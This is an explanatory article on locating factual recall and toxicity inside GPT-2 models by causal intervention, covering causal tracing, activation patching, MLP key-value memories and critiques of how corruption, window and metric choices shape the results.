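# Locating factual recall and toxicity inside language models by causal intervention

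## Language models, interventions and what it means to locate a behaviour

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Its abilities come from training on large amounts of text, not from rules a programmer wrote, so nobody knows in advance which of its millions or billions of numbers do what. Localisation is the claim that a particular part of a model is responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers test such claims by causal intervention: they change the part, leave the rest unchanged and measure what happens to the output. The two behaviours they have studied most closely this way are the recall of facts, as when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the production of toxic text. Much of the work uses GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2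 is far smaller than the models of 2026, but anyone can download it and examine its internals.

### How a transformer computes its output

GPT-2, like almost every major language model since, is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024, and GPT-2 XL, the largest, has 48 layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

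Each layer contains two modules. Attention carries information between tokens: for every token it computes weighted mixtures of vectors from that token and the ones before it, with several units, the attention heads, working in parallel. The MLP module (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward layer") processes each token separately. Neither module replaces the hidden state. Each adds a vector to it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues write the state of a token after layer l as

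h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of attention and m(l) the output of the MLP module. This running sum is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state h by a vocabulary matrix E, which has one row e_w for each token w. The dot product e_w · h is the score of token w. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

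Because the final state is a sum, one can split it into the contributions of single modules and compare them. These contributions are not independent, because every module takes the running sum as its input. A change to the output of layer 5, for example, also changes what layer 6 and all the layers above it compute.

### MLP modules as key-value memories

An MLP module consists of two weight matrices with a non-linear function f between them. The units in the middle are its neurons, 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in GPT-2 Medium. Each neuron i has a key vector k_i, from the first matrix, and a value vector v_i, from the second. For an input x the neuron's activation is c_i = f(x · k_i), and the output of the module (leaving out constant bias terms) is

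m = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + … + c_n v_n

After training, the value vectors are fixed and only the activations depend on the text. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading this formula as a memory in which each key detects a pattern in the input and its value holds what the model should add to the residual stream when that pattern occurs. One reason to study feed-forward layers is that they hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

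To test the idea, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and looked up the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The passages often shared only their last word in the lower layers, but shared a topic, such as television shows, in the upper layers. For the values, the researchers compared the token that each value vector promotes most with the token that followed the key's top passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent. That is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but the experiment still gives much stronger evidence that keys detect patterns than that values store answers.

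How does one tell which token a value vector promotes? The method is to multiply it by the vocabulary matrix, as if it were a final hidden state. A neuron with activation c adds c(e_w · v) to the score of token w. The factor e_w · v is the same for every input, so ranking the whole vocabulary by it gives a list of the words that the neuron pushes up whenever it is active. Suppose that e_w · v is 1.5 and the activation is 2. The score of w rises by 3, and its odds against a token that the vector leaves alone grow by a factor of e³, about 20. (This counts only the direct contribution to the output and ignores a normalisation step as well as whatever later layers do in response.)

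Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, asked annotators to look for a common theme in the 30 top tokens of sampled value vectors. One vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The annotators could tie 37 per cent of the top tokens in GPT-2 to a concept, against 16 per cent for random vectors with matching statistics. Most tokens were left unexplained, though the paper argues that the figure is an underestimate because people find it hard to spot themes in word fragments without context. Later work has been more favourable to the approach. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with separate networks trained to break a model's activations into more readable features.

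A neuron that people can interpret may not determine the model's output. In the 16-layer model of the 2020 paper, a typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's summed output had a different top token from every individual value vector in that layer.

### One answer and many texts

Facts suit this kind of research because they are easy to score. Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt states the subject and relation, and the experimenter measures the probability the model assigns to the object and whether an intervention changes it.

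Toxicity has no correct next token, so researchers let the model write and measure toxicity by a classifier's score of the text. Geva and colleagues (2022) used 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that includes openings that tend to draw very toxic continuations. GPT-2 wrote 20 tokens after each prompt, and the Perspective API, an automated tool for detecting toxicity, scored the text. It gave 58.5 per cent of the continuations a score above 0.5, the threshold for counting them as toxic. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used much the same method with 1,199 prompts.

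A claim about where toxicity sits in a model describes an average over many texts, and any errors the classifier makes will affect it. A model that has stopped writing sensible English will also be rated as non-toxic, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with facts. These studies therefore also report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

### Reading a state and changing it

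Probing classifiers are the older way to look for information inside a model. A researcher collects hidden states, labels them with some property of the text, such as whether it is toxic, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the state. If the classifier succeeds, the states contain information about the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its shortcomings. The main worry is that the model may never use the information the probe finds. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, adds that a powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself, or memorise the labels, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model.

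Activation patching changes the model's internal state, so it can test whether an activation affects the output, which a probe cannot do. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second and observes the output. In Kendiukhov's example, the first prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the second is about the Colosseum. If copying a single activation from the Eiffel Tower run changes the model's answer about the Colosseum from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation has a causal role in the answer.

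The theory behind patching is causal mediation analysis, which comes from statistics. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, explains it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own influence on the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable on the path between cause and outcome. Three quantities matter:

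- The total effect is the difference in outcome with and without the drug, with patients free to take aspirin as they like.
- The direct effect is what remains when patients receive the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The indirect effect is what happens when patients do not receive the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if he is given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, the drug's total effect is 1. The direct effect, measured by giving the drug without aspirin, is 0 because he stays ill. The indirect effect, measured by giving aspirin without the drug, is also 0, assuming aspirin alone does not cure him. Measuring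 only the indirect effect would therefore miss aspirin's role in his recovery.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this framework to language models, with gender bias as the test case. Researchers can run a model twice on the same input, with and without the treatment, which they cannot do with a patient. In their worked example, after "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these to 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

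In this example with invented numbers, one component is the mediator. Keeping the word "nurse" but giving the component its activation from the "man" run measures the indirect effect. If the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.42, the indirect effect is 0.42/0.14 − 1 = 2. Using the word "man" but holding the component at its "nurse" value measures the direct effect. If the ratio is then 12.6, the direct effect is 12.6/0.14 − 1 = 89. Most of the word's influence therefore bypasses this component.

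In the smallest GPT-2, Vig and colleagues needed only 10 of the 144 attention heads to match the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six they selected came from layers 4 and 5. They also intervened on single coordinates of the hidden state, which they call neurons (not the units inside an MLP module). About 4 per cent of these were enough, and most of those were in the embedding layer and the first layer above it. The same bias is therefore centred in the middle of the network or at the bottom, depending on the kind of component. The test may also have contributed to this difference, since they used different sentences for heads and neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey that sorts interpretability research by type of mediator, argues that the choice of mediator should depend on the study's goal.

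Adding up the effects of single components can also mislead. For attention heads, the sum of the separate indirect effects came within about 11 per cent of the joint effect. For neurons in the smallest GPT-2, the separate effects summed to 4.0 while the joint effect was 112.3, so a search that tests neurons one at a time would miss nearly all of the joint effect.

Meng and colleagues adapted the method to facts as causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a fact with noise and then restores one clean state at a time. In causal tracing, the total effect is the drop in the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much of that probability the restored state recovers. They set the direct effect aside as noisy and uninformative.

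### Four things that "located here" can mean

When researchers say a behaviour is located in part of a model, they may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that a part of a model carries the relevant information, and a successful probe is enough to support it. This claim does little to locate a behaviour, because many parts carry the same information at once. For example, the embedding of the word "nurse" already identifies the profession before any layer processes it.

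A part of a model is sufficient for a behaviour if restoring the part's clean activation in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. It is necessary if corrupting it in a clean run destroys the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the difference with a toy circuit, in which an attention head passes on the word "Nobel" and a neuron in the next layer combines it with the word "Peace". Corrupting either word, the head or the neuron makes the behaviour fail, so all of them are necessary. But restoring the head alone does not bring the behaviour back while "Peace" is still missing. Only the neuron is sufficient by itself. Backup components can be sufficient without being necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring either one is enough, and corrupting only one changes nothing.

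Both tests have technical weaknesses. Researchers often test necessity by setting an activation to zero, but *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, cautions that this pushes the network outside its normal range of activations, so the behaviour may fail because of general damage. Sufficiency tests can mislead when the experimenter patches only one direction within an activation vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that such a direction can combine two unrelated ones: one that differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output, and another that does affect the output. The patch then works even though the model was not using the combined direction to represent the concept.

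The remaining claim is the practical one that this is the best place to change the behaviour. Successfully changing the behaviour there does not prove the other three claims. For example, Geva and colleagues (2022) searched GPT-2 by hand for ten value vectors that promote words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed the activations of those neurons at a high value. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. The ten neurons were a very good place to intervene on toxicity, but because they promote safe and polite words, they are very unlikely to be its source.

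## How causal tracing finds the states that carry a fact

Causal tracing tests for sufficiency. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to find which internal states of GPT-2 XL lead the model to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

### Three runs of one sentence

GPT-2 splits this sentence into seven tokens ("Needle" becomes "Need" and "le"). GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so the hidden states form a grid of 7 × 48 = 336 states, with one column for each token. Because attention never carries information back to earlier tokens, the states at "le" can depend on "Space" but not on "downtown".

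Causal tracing runs the model on the sentence three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence as usual. The experimenter saves all the hidden states and notes the probability of "Seattle", P.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leaves "is in downtown" alone. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in ordinary text. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to P*.
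3. In the corrupted run with restoration, the subject has the same noise, but at one token i and one layer l the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual. The probability of "Seattle" is now P*(i, l).

The two effects are differences between these probabilities:

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of state (i, l) = P*(i, l) − P*

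As an invented example, suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 80 per cent in the clean run and 10 per cent in the corrupted run. If restoring the state at "le" in layer 15 raises it to 52 per cent, the total effect is 70 percentage points and the indirect effect is 42, so this one vector recovers 60 per cent of the probability lost to the noise. An indirect effect can be negative if restoring the state makes the right answer less likely than it was in the corrupted run. Repeating the third run for every position in the grid gives a heatmap of indirect effects, which is the causal trace of the sentence.

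The noise makes the test informative. In an undamaged run, many columns contain information about the Space Needle, and replacing one state with an identical copy would change nothing. In the third run, the restored vector is the only clean source of information about the subject. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, that vector must contain enough information about the Space Needle to identify the city, in a form the rest of the network can use.

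Two corners of the grid produce large effects whatever the model does in between. The model computes its output from the last token's final state, so restoring that state always recovers the full total effect. If the subject is a single token, restoring its embedding removes the noise. Strong effects far from both corners are more interesting, because strong effects at the corners are no evidence about where a fact is recalled.

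### The results for 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues wanted facts that GPT-2 XL could already recall. They gave the model prompts based on CounterFact, let it continue with the most probable token at each step, and kept the texts in which it generated the correct object before any other capitalised word. They used the text before the object as the new prompt. They then drew 1,000 of these new prompts at random and ran each one with ten samples of noise.

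In the clean runs, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0 per cent. Because the model had picked the most probable token at each step, the correct token always ranked first, though often with a low probability. In the corrupted runs, the average fell to 8.47 per cent, and the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

Nearly a third of the original probability therefore remains after the corruption. Much of this probably comes from the rest of the prompt, since a word like "downtown" limits the plausible answers to cities. Some information about the subject may also remain despite the noise. Causal tracing cannot locate the source of this remaining probability, because it measures only what the noise removes.

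The table gives the average recovery from restoring different parts of the computation. The last column shows each figure divided by the total effect of 18.6 points.

| What the experimenter restores | Points recovered | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state at the last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten adjacent MLP outputs at the last subject token | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs at the last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
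| Ten adjacent attention outputs at the last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

(The paper numbers layers from 0, so layer 15 is the sixteenth of 48. The 8.0 points in the last row follow from the paper's restored probability of 16.5 per cent.)

The shares need not add up to 100 per cent, because when information passes through one place and then another, restoring it at either can recover the same probability. The first and last rows may well be two points on one route.

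A number in the paper's appendix does not fit the first row. The appendix gives the average probability after restoring the single state at layer 15 as 15.0 per cent, which is only 6.5 points above the corrupted level of 8.47 per cent. A recovery of 8.7 points would need a probability of about 17.2 per cent. The appendix also gives 15.0 per cent for the ten MLP outputs, which matches the 6.6 points in the main text apart from rounding, so the MLP figure was most likely repeated by mistake in the sentence about the single state. If 15.0 per cent were correct for the single state, that state's share of the total effect would fall from 47 to 35 per cent, which would still be large for one vector out of several hundred.

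#### Ten modules at a time

The MLP and attention figures show the effect of restoring the outputs of ten adjacent modules of the same type at once. A window plotted at layer l covers layers l − 4 to l + 5. Meng and colleagues used these windows because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module generally had a negligible effect. They concluded that the decisive information accumulates over several layers. The MLP effect is largest for the window at layer 17, which covers layers 13 to 22.

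The curve's peak at layer 17 means that ten modules around that layer, roughly a fifth of the network's depth, together recover about a third of the lost probability. It does not mean that the MLP module of layer 17 recalls the fact. The curve is smooth partly because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers.

For the same reason, the table's hidden-state effect is not directly comparable with its MLP effect. A hidden state at layer 15 contains the token's embedding and everything that the modules in layers 0 to 15 have added at that token, while the MLP window contains only ten MLP outputs, seven of them from layers above 15. The MLP and attention windows at the last subject token are comparable, because both consist of ten module outputs at the same token. The MLP effect there is four times as large as the attention effect.

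#### What the averages leave out

Picking the best place separately for each fact gives a much higher recovery. The most effective single state at the last subject token restores the probability to 19.5 per cent on average, a recovery of 11.0 points instead of 8.7. The difference is larger for MLP outputs. Meng and colleagues typically found a run of ten MLP outputs in an individual text that nearly restored the original prediction. These runs restored the probability to 23.6 per cent on average, a recovery of 15.1 points, or 81 per cent of the total effect, compared with 6.6 points for the window that works best on average.

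Part of this gap is a selection effect, since the highest of many noisy measurements is always above their average. But a gap of more than two to one suggests that facts differ a good deal in where their effects peak. The averages are therefore stronger evidence about the typical fact than about whether any particular fact depends on the window at layer 17.

Averaging probabilities also gives confident answers more weight. A fact with a clean probability of 90 per cent can lose and recover up to 90 points, while one with a clean probability of 5 per cent can contribute at most 5. The mean trace therefore mostly reflects the facts to which GPT-2 XL assigned the highest clean probabilities.

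### An early site and a late site

The average heatmap has two regions with strong effects. One is at the last token of the prompt ("downtown" in the example), in the upper layers just before the output. Meng and colleagues call this the late site and found it unsurprising, since the answer has to reach that position. Attention outputs have the strongest effect there.

They presented the other region as a new discovery. It lies at the last subject token, the "le" of "Needle", and is strongest in the middle layers. At this early site, the MLP outputs have large effects and the attention outputs have small ones. They also plotted the averages with 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show that the peaks at both sites are clearly higher than the effects at surrounding positions.

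The last subject token may be special because it is the first position at which the model has received the whole name. At "Space", the sentence could still be about a space station or the Space Shuttle, and the model cannot attend to later words.

The same constraint limits what the early site can contain. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the words that indicate a location come after the subject, so the model's states at "le" cannot depend on whether the prompt goes on to concern the tower's city, height or architect. If the state at "le" is enough to recover "Seattle", it must contain the city as one of several properties of the Space Needle, and some later step must select it. This does not hold for prompts that mention the relation first, such as "The capital of Canada is".

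An early version of the paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, illustrates the two sites without adding noise. It uses one sentence about the footballer Megan Rapinoe and another about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. Copying a single hidden state from the Rapinoe sentence into the O'Neal sentence can change the predicted sport from basketball to soccer, and the states that have this effect come from the same two sites. In one respect this is stronger evidence than a restoration, though it comes from only one pair of athletes. The copied state produces a specific wrong answer, so it must carry something about Rapinoe and cannot just be helping a damaged network work again.

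In that version, the early site also corresponds to "knowing" a fact and the late site to "saying" a word. Tracing alone cannot justify these labels, because it shows only that both sites affect the probability of one token. The case for calling the early site knowledge depends on experiments in which Meng and colleagues edited the model and tried other wordings.

The early site could also be an artefact of the method. In the standard procedure, the last subject token is the last token that receives noise, so it might stand out only because the tokens after it start out clean. Meng and colleagues tested this by also adding noise to the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller, because the model lost part of the relation, but they still peaked at the last subject token. That answers this concern, although *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) found that causal tracing results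 are highly sensitive to the type and amount of noise.

Integrated gradients, a different method, did not find the early site. It estimates how much each internal value contributes to an output by adding up the output's sensitivity to small changes in that value. Meng and colleagues applied it to the same sentences and got scattered heatmaps, in which neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP modules stood out. They argued that the method responds to local features and misses the larger structure of the computation. They may be right, since causal tracing restores a whole clean vector, which is a much bigger intervention than a small change. But the comparison can't show which method is correct, because nobody had an independent record of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts.

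### Freezing the MLP modules

Restoring a hidden state does not by itself show which modules use it. If the experimenter restores the state at "le" in layer 5, all the MLP modules above it in the same column receive better input and produce better output, and the recovery may depend on them. Alternatively, the restored vector may travel up the residual stream until attention copies it to a later token, with no contribution from the MLP modules.

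To separate the two possibilities, Meng and colleagues recorded the outputs of the MLP modules at the last subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state as before, but held those MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The restored state could still pass to later layers at that token, and attention could still read it, but it could no longer change the MLP outputs there.

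In the lowest layers, the restored states lost most of their effect under this treatment, and in typical individual cases they lost all of it. In the higher layers, the effect hardly changed. The transition begins at about layer 18. Meng and colleagues concluded that a low-layer state matters as an input to the MLP modules above it, while a high-layer state already contains their output. In key-value memory terms, the state serves as a key below the middle layers and holds the retrieved value above them.

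The freezing test is the best evidence in the paper that the middle MLP modules do something essential. It shows that a clean low-layer state is of little use unless the MLP modules can process it, while the ten-layer windows show only that clean MLP outputs are enough to recover part of the answer. Of the tracing experiments, it is the closest to a test of necessity, but it takes place inside a corrupted run and does not disable the modules in an otherwise clean one. The follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), repeated the test on another model, GPT-J, and also froze the attention modules at the last subject token. It concluded that attention there is not an important mediator of recall.

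The design makes the result look a little cleaner than it is. Freezing must have less effect towards the top of the network because fewer modules are left to freeze. The number of MLP modules above the restored state falls from 42 at layer 5 to seven at layer 40. Some convergence was therefore certain in advance, but it is informative that the change begins around layer 18, with 29 modules still above the restored state.

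The other problem is that the frozen outputs, which the modules computed from a garbled subject, still add to the residual stream. Some of the lost effect may come from this interference rather than from the missing recall.

### The hypothesis about storage

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism. In their account, the hidden state at "le" identifies the Space Needle by the time it reaches the middle layers. The MLP modules there take this state as input, and each adds some of what the model has memorised about the tower to the residual stream. Their outputs accumulate over several layers, and attention in the upper layers then copies this information to "downtown", where the model predicts "Seattle".

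On the project's website, Meng and colleagues describe this hypothesis of localised factual association, which places the recall of a fact in the MLP modules of a range of middle layers, at the last token of the subject. It fits well with earlier work by Geva and colleagues, who proposed that MLP modules act as memories, and by Elhage and colleagues, who described attention heads that copy information from one token to another.

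The paper also conjectures that the order of the middle layers has no further importance, and that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP modules. The conjecture draws on an earlier experiment on BERT, a different kind of transformer, in which swapping adjacent layers barely changed the model's behaviour.

The conjecture makes the hypothesis less local than it first appears. If the middle modules are interchangeable, no single module is the place for facts about the Space Needle, and the peak at layer 17 marks roughly the centre of a region. The conjecture concerns where a fact could be written, which doesn't establish where the original training stored it. A model could spread every fact over a dozen layers even if any one of those layers had room for it.

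Causal tracing changes only activations, but a stored fact must be in the weights. An MLP module's output depends on both its weights and its input, so if clean MLP outputs restore "Seattle", the module's weights may have supplied the link between the tower and the city, or earlier layers may have supplied much of it and the module may have amplified it. The freezing test makes the first explanation more likely, because restoring low-layer states has little effect when the MLP modules are frozen. But it does not rule out that several kinds of module contribute. Meng and colleagues therefore called their account a hypothesis, and developed ROME to test it by changing the weights of one middle MLP module.

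### Facts that break the pattern

The appendix of the 2022 paper shows individual traces as well as averages, and some traces differ considerably from the average. The pattern holds in some awkward cases, such as NTFS, a file system whose name the model processes letter by letter. When GPT-2 XL names Microsoft as the developer of NTFS, the MLP modules at the last letter are decisive.

In a sentence about "Windows Media Player", the strong effects occur at "Windows" rather than at the last words of the name, and the information also seems to pass through attention at "Media". This makes sense because the word "Windows" is enough to identify the company. Similarly, in a sentence about the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the state at "Mitsubishi" has a strong effect, while the state at "Electric" does not.

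These two exceptions weaken the hypothesis relatively little, because it could be restated to say that recall happens at the token where the subject becomes identifiable, which is usually the last token of a name but sometimes an earlier one. The restated version is harder to test, however, because someone has to decide which token identifies each name and may be tempted to decide after seeing the trace. It also cannot explain another example, in which the last subject token has only a weak effect and no other token in the name has a strong effect instead.

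Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that such cases are too common to ignore. They repeated the tracing of GPT-2 XL with the original settings and found the same separation on average, with MLP effects at the early site and attention effects at the late one. But they also found a weaker MLP effect at the late site, which a strict separation would not predict. They report that many individual facts show no clear separation, and one of their examples, a trace from the 2022 paper, has MLP effects at both sites.

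They then traced grammar in the same way. To complete a sentence about "the authors" with "are" instead of "is", a model has to track whether the subject is plural. In this task, the MLP modules had their strongest effects in layers 30 to 35, later than the attention modules, which peaked at about layer 25. The pattern of early MLP and late attention effects disappeared both here and in the agreement between words like "these" and their nouns.

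This could support the 2022 hypothesis, because it means that causal tracing does not produce an early MLP site for every task, but Niu and colleagues reject that reading. They argue that the pattern does not separate facts from grammar, since many facts lack it too, and they call the original account an oversimplification. Their objection is strongest against the claim that recall always follows the same two stages, but they still find the average effect at the early site in their own replication.

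Some exceptions raise a different problem, because the model may not be recalling a fact at all. One prompt is about where Madame de Montesson, an eighteenth-century French writer, died. The decisive token is "Madame". That title would suggest France whoever held it, so GPT-2 XL may have predicted the right city without having stored any facts about her. Another prompt is about which instrument a musician plays. The model's confidence in its answer is low, and no run of MLP outputs inside the musician's name is decisive. The model seems to rely on the word "performing" and guess the piano.

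Both prompts counted as known facts because the answers were correct. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) later distinguished facts that a model recalls from answers it reaches by a rule of thumb and answers it guesses. It notes that the 2022 conclusion rests on CounterFact samples chosen because GPT-2 XL answers them correctly (it reports 1,209 samples, while the original description gives 1,000). A correct answer does not show which of these processes produced it, so the average trace may mix them in unknown proportions.

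## How the choice of corruption, window and measure changes the result

For their 2022 traces, Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise, restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time and measured the probability of a single token. Other, equally reasonable choices give noticeably different maps of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts.

### Noise or another subject

When Meng and colleagues cut the standard deviation of their noise to a third, the total effect became so small that a restored state had hardly any lost probability to recover. They also tried uniform noise between −3 and +3 standard deviations, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. Both gave effects large enough to trace but smaller than with the standard noise. This is expected for the uniform noise, because its standard deviation is only about 1.7 times that of the embeddings.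 They concluded that the method is robust to the choice of noise, and the test in which they also corrupted the token after the subject supports this conclusion.

All these variants replace the subject with vectors that don't correspond to any real word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with swapping in another subject, which produces an ordinary sentence. They built 145 pairs of prompts from the facts that Meng and colleagues had used, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", for which the answer is Kyoto. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, so a state from one fits the same position in the other, and each prompt was used in turn as the clean one. This sample is easier than the 1,000 facts of 2022, since GPT-2 XL gives the correct token an average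 probability of 49.0 per cent on these prompts, against 27.0 per cent on those facts.

They then restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. They found the familiar peak at around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with noise, but it no longer stood out when they swapped subjects instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They found the same kind of difference in GPT-2 Large.

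Some of this gap may arise because noise hides everything about the subject, while a swap hides only what distinguishes one subject from the other. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses those that lead the model to predict a country, because they play the same role in both. If the middle MLP modules also supply such shared information, restoring it would help after noise but not after a swap.

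An experimenter can choose what to trace by choosing the corruption. For a sentence about the Colosseum, replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces the landmark, translating the sentence into Italian traces the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces which property the model selects. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task.

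Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts parts of the model that would work normally on any real sentence. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behaviour to a group of attention heads, including three "name movers" that attend to a name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these three heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made them attend to "John" instead, but otherwise they worked as before. Adding noise to the same token made them split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers' attention recovered the answer fully after a replacement, but only about halfway after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative,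 and it concerns names in a sentence rather than stored facts.

Noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks. In Zhang and Nanda's arithmetic tests on GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave effects up to four times as concentrated as noise did for addition and subtraction, while the two methods gave nearly the same result for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda still recommend swapping where a suitable counterpart exists, because the model then processes the kind of sentence it might actually encounter.

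The result also depends on which word is corrupted. In the John and Mary task, corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three in five of the six combinations of method and measure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise warns that different corruptions can yield different circuits, or sets of working parts, from the same model and task.

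For factual recall, much of the height of the 2022 peak therefore comes from the noise corruption. The evidence that middle MLP modules contribute to recall is stronger than the evidence that they are the decisive site.

### Restoring several layers at once

A ten-layer window spreads out any effect it contains. Suppose only the module at layer 20 matters and restoring it recovers 6 points. Every window containing layer 20 then recovers 6 points, so the plot shows a plateau from layer 15 to layer 24. A reader could easily mistake the plateau for a broad region of recall.

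Windows can also make a weak peak look strong, if restoring several modules together has a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone. Zhang and Nanda tested this by restoring each module alone and adding up the effects over the same layers. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the 2022 experiments, the peak effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peaks of the corresponding sums. The single-layer effects had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

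One suggestion is that several modules may together perform a step that none can perform alone, in which case the window is the right thing to study. Alternatively, restoring neighbouring layers together may simply stop corrupted information from flowing through them.

Some of the excess may also come from the softmax. For example, two modules might each add 2 to the score of the correct answer, which has a probability of 1 per cent in the corrupted run. Restoring either module raises the probability to 6.9 per cent, a gain of 5.9 points. Restoring both raises it to 35.5 per cent, a gain of 34.5 points. That is nearly three times the sum of the separate gains, even though the modules do not interact. The softmax cannot explain all of the excess, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20 per cent across all their measures, including one based directly on the scores.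 They recommend trying single layers first and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

A token's score before the softmax is its logit. Besides the probability of the correct answer, researchers commonly use two other measures:

- The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Researchers often rescale it so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for full recovery.
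- The KL divergence compares the whole output with that of the clean run. It is the sum over all tokens w of P_clean(w) · ln(P_clean(w) / P(w)), and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. A successful restoration makes it smaller.

These measures can rank components differently. In this invented example, the model chooses between three tokens and the correct answer is "Paris". Restoring component A raises the logits of both cities, "Paris" and "Rome", by 1.39. Restoring component B only lowers the logit of "Rome", by the same amount.

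| Run | Paris | Rome | the | Gain in probability of "Paris" | Gain in logit difference | Fall in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 5% | 35% | | | |
| Corrupted | 5% | 20% | 75% | | | |
| A restored | 11.4% | 45.7% | 42.9% | 6.4 points | 0 | 0.34 |
| B restored | 5.9% | 5.9% | 88.2% | 0.9 points | 1.39 | 0.09 |

Probability and KL divergence rank A first, while the logit difference ranks B first and gives A a score of zero. Which ranking is more useful depends on the question. Component A makes city names more likely but does not favour Paris over Rome. Component B favours Paris over Rome, but only by making Rome less likely, and "Paris" remains an improbable answer.

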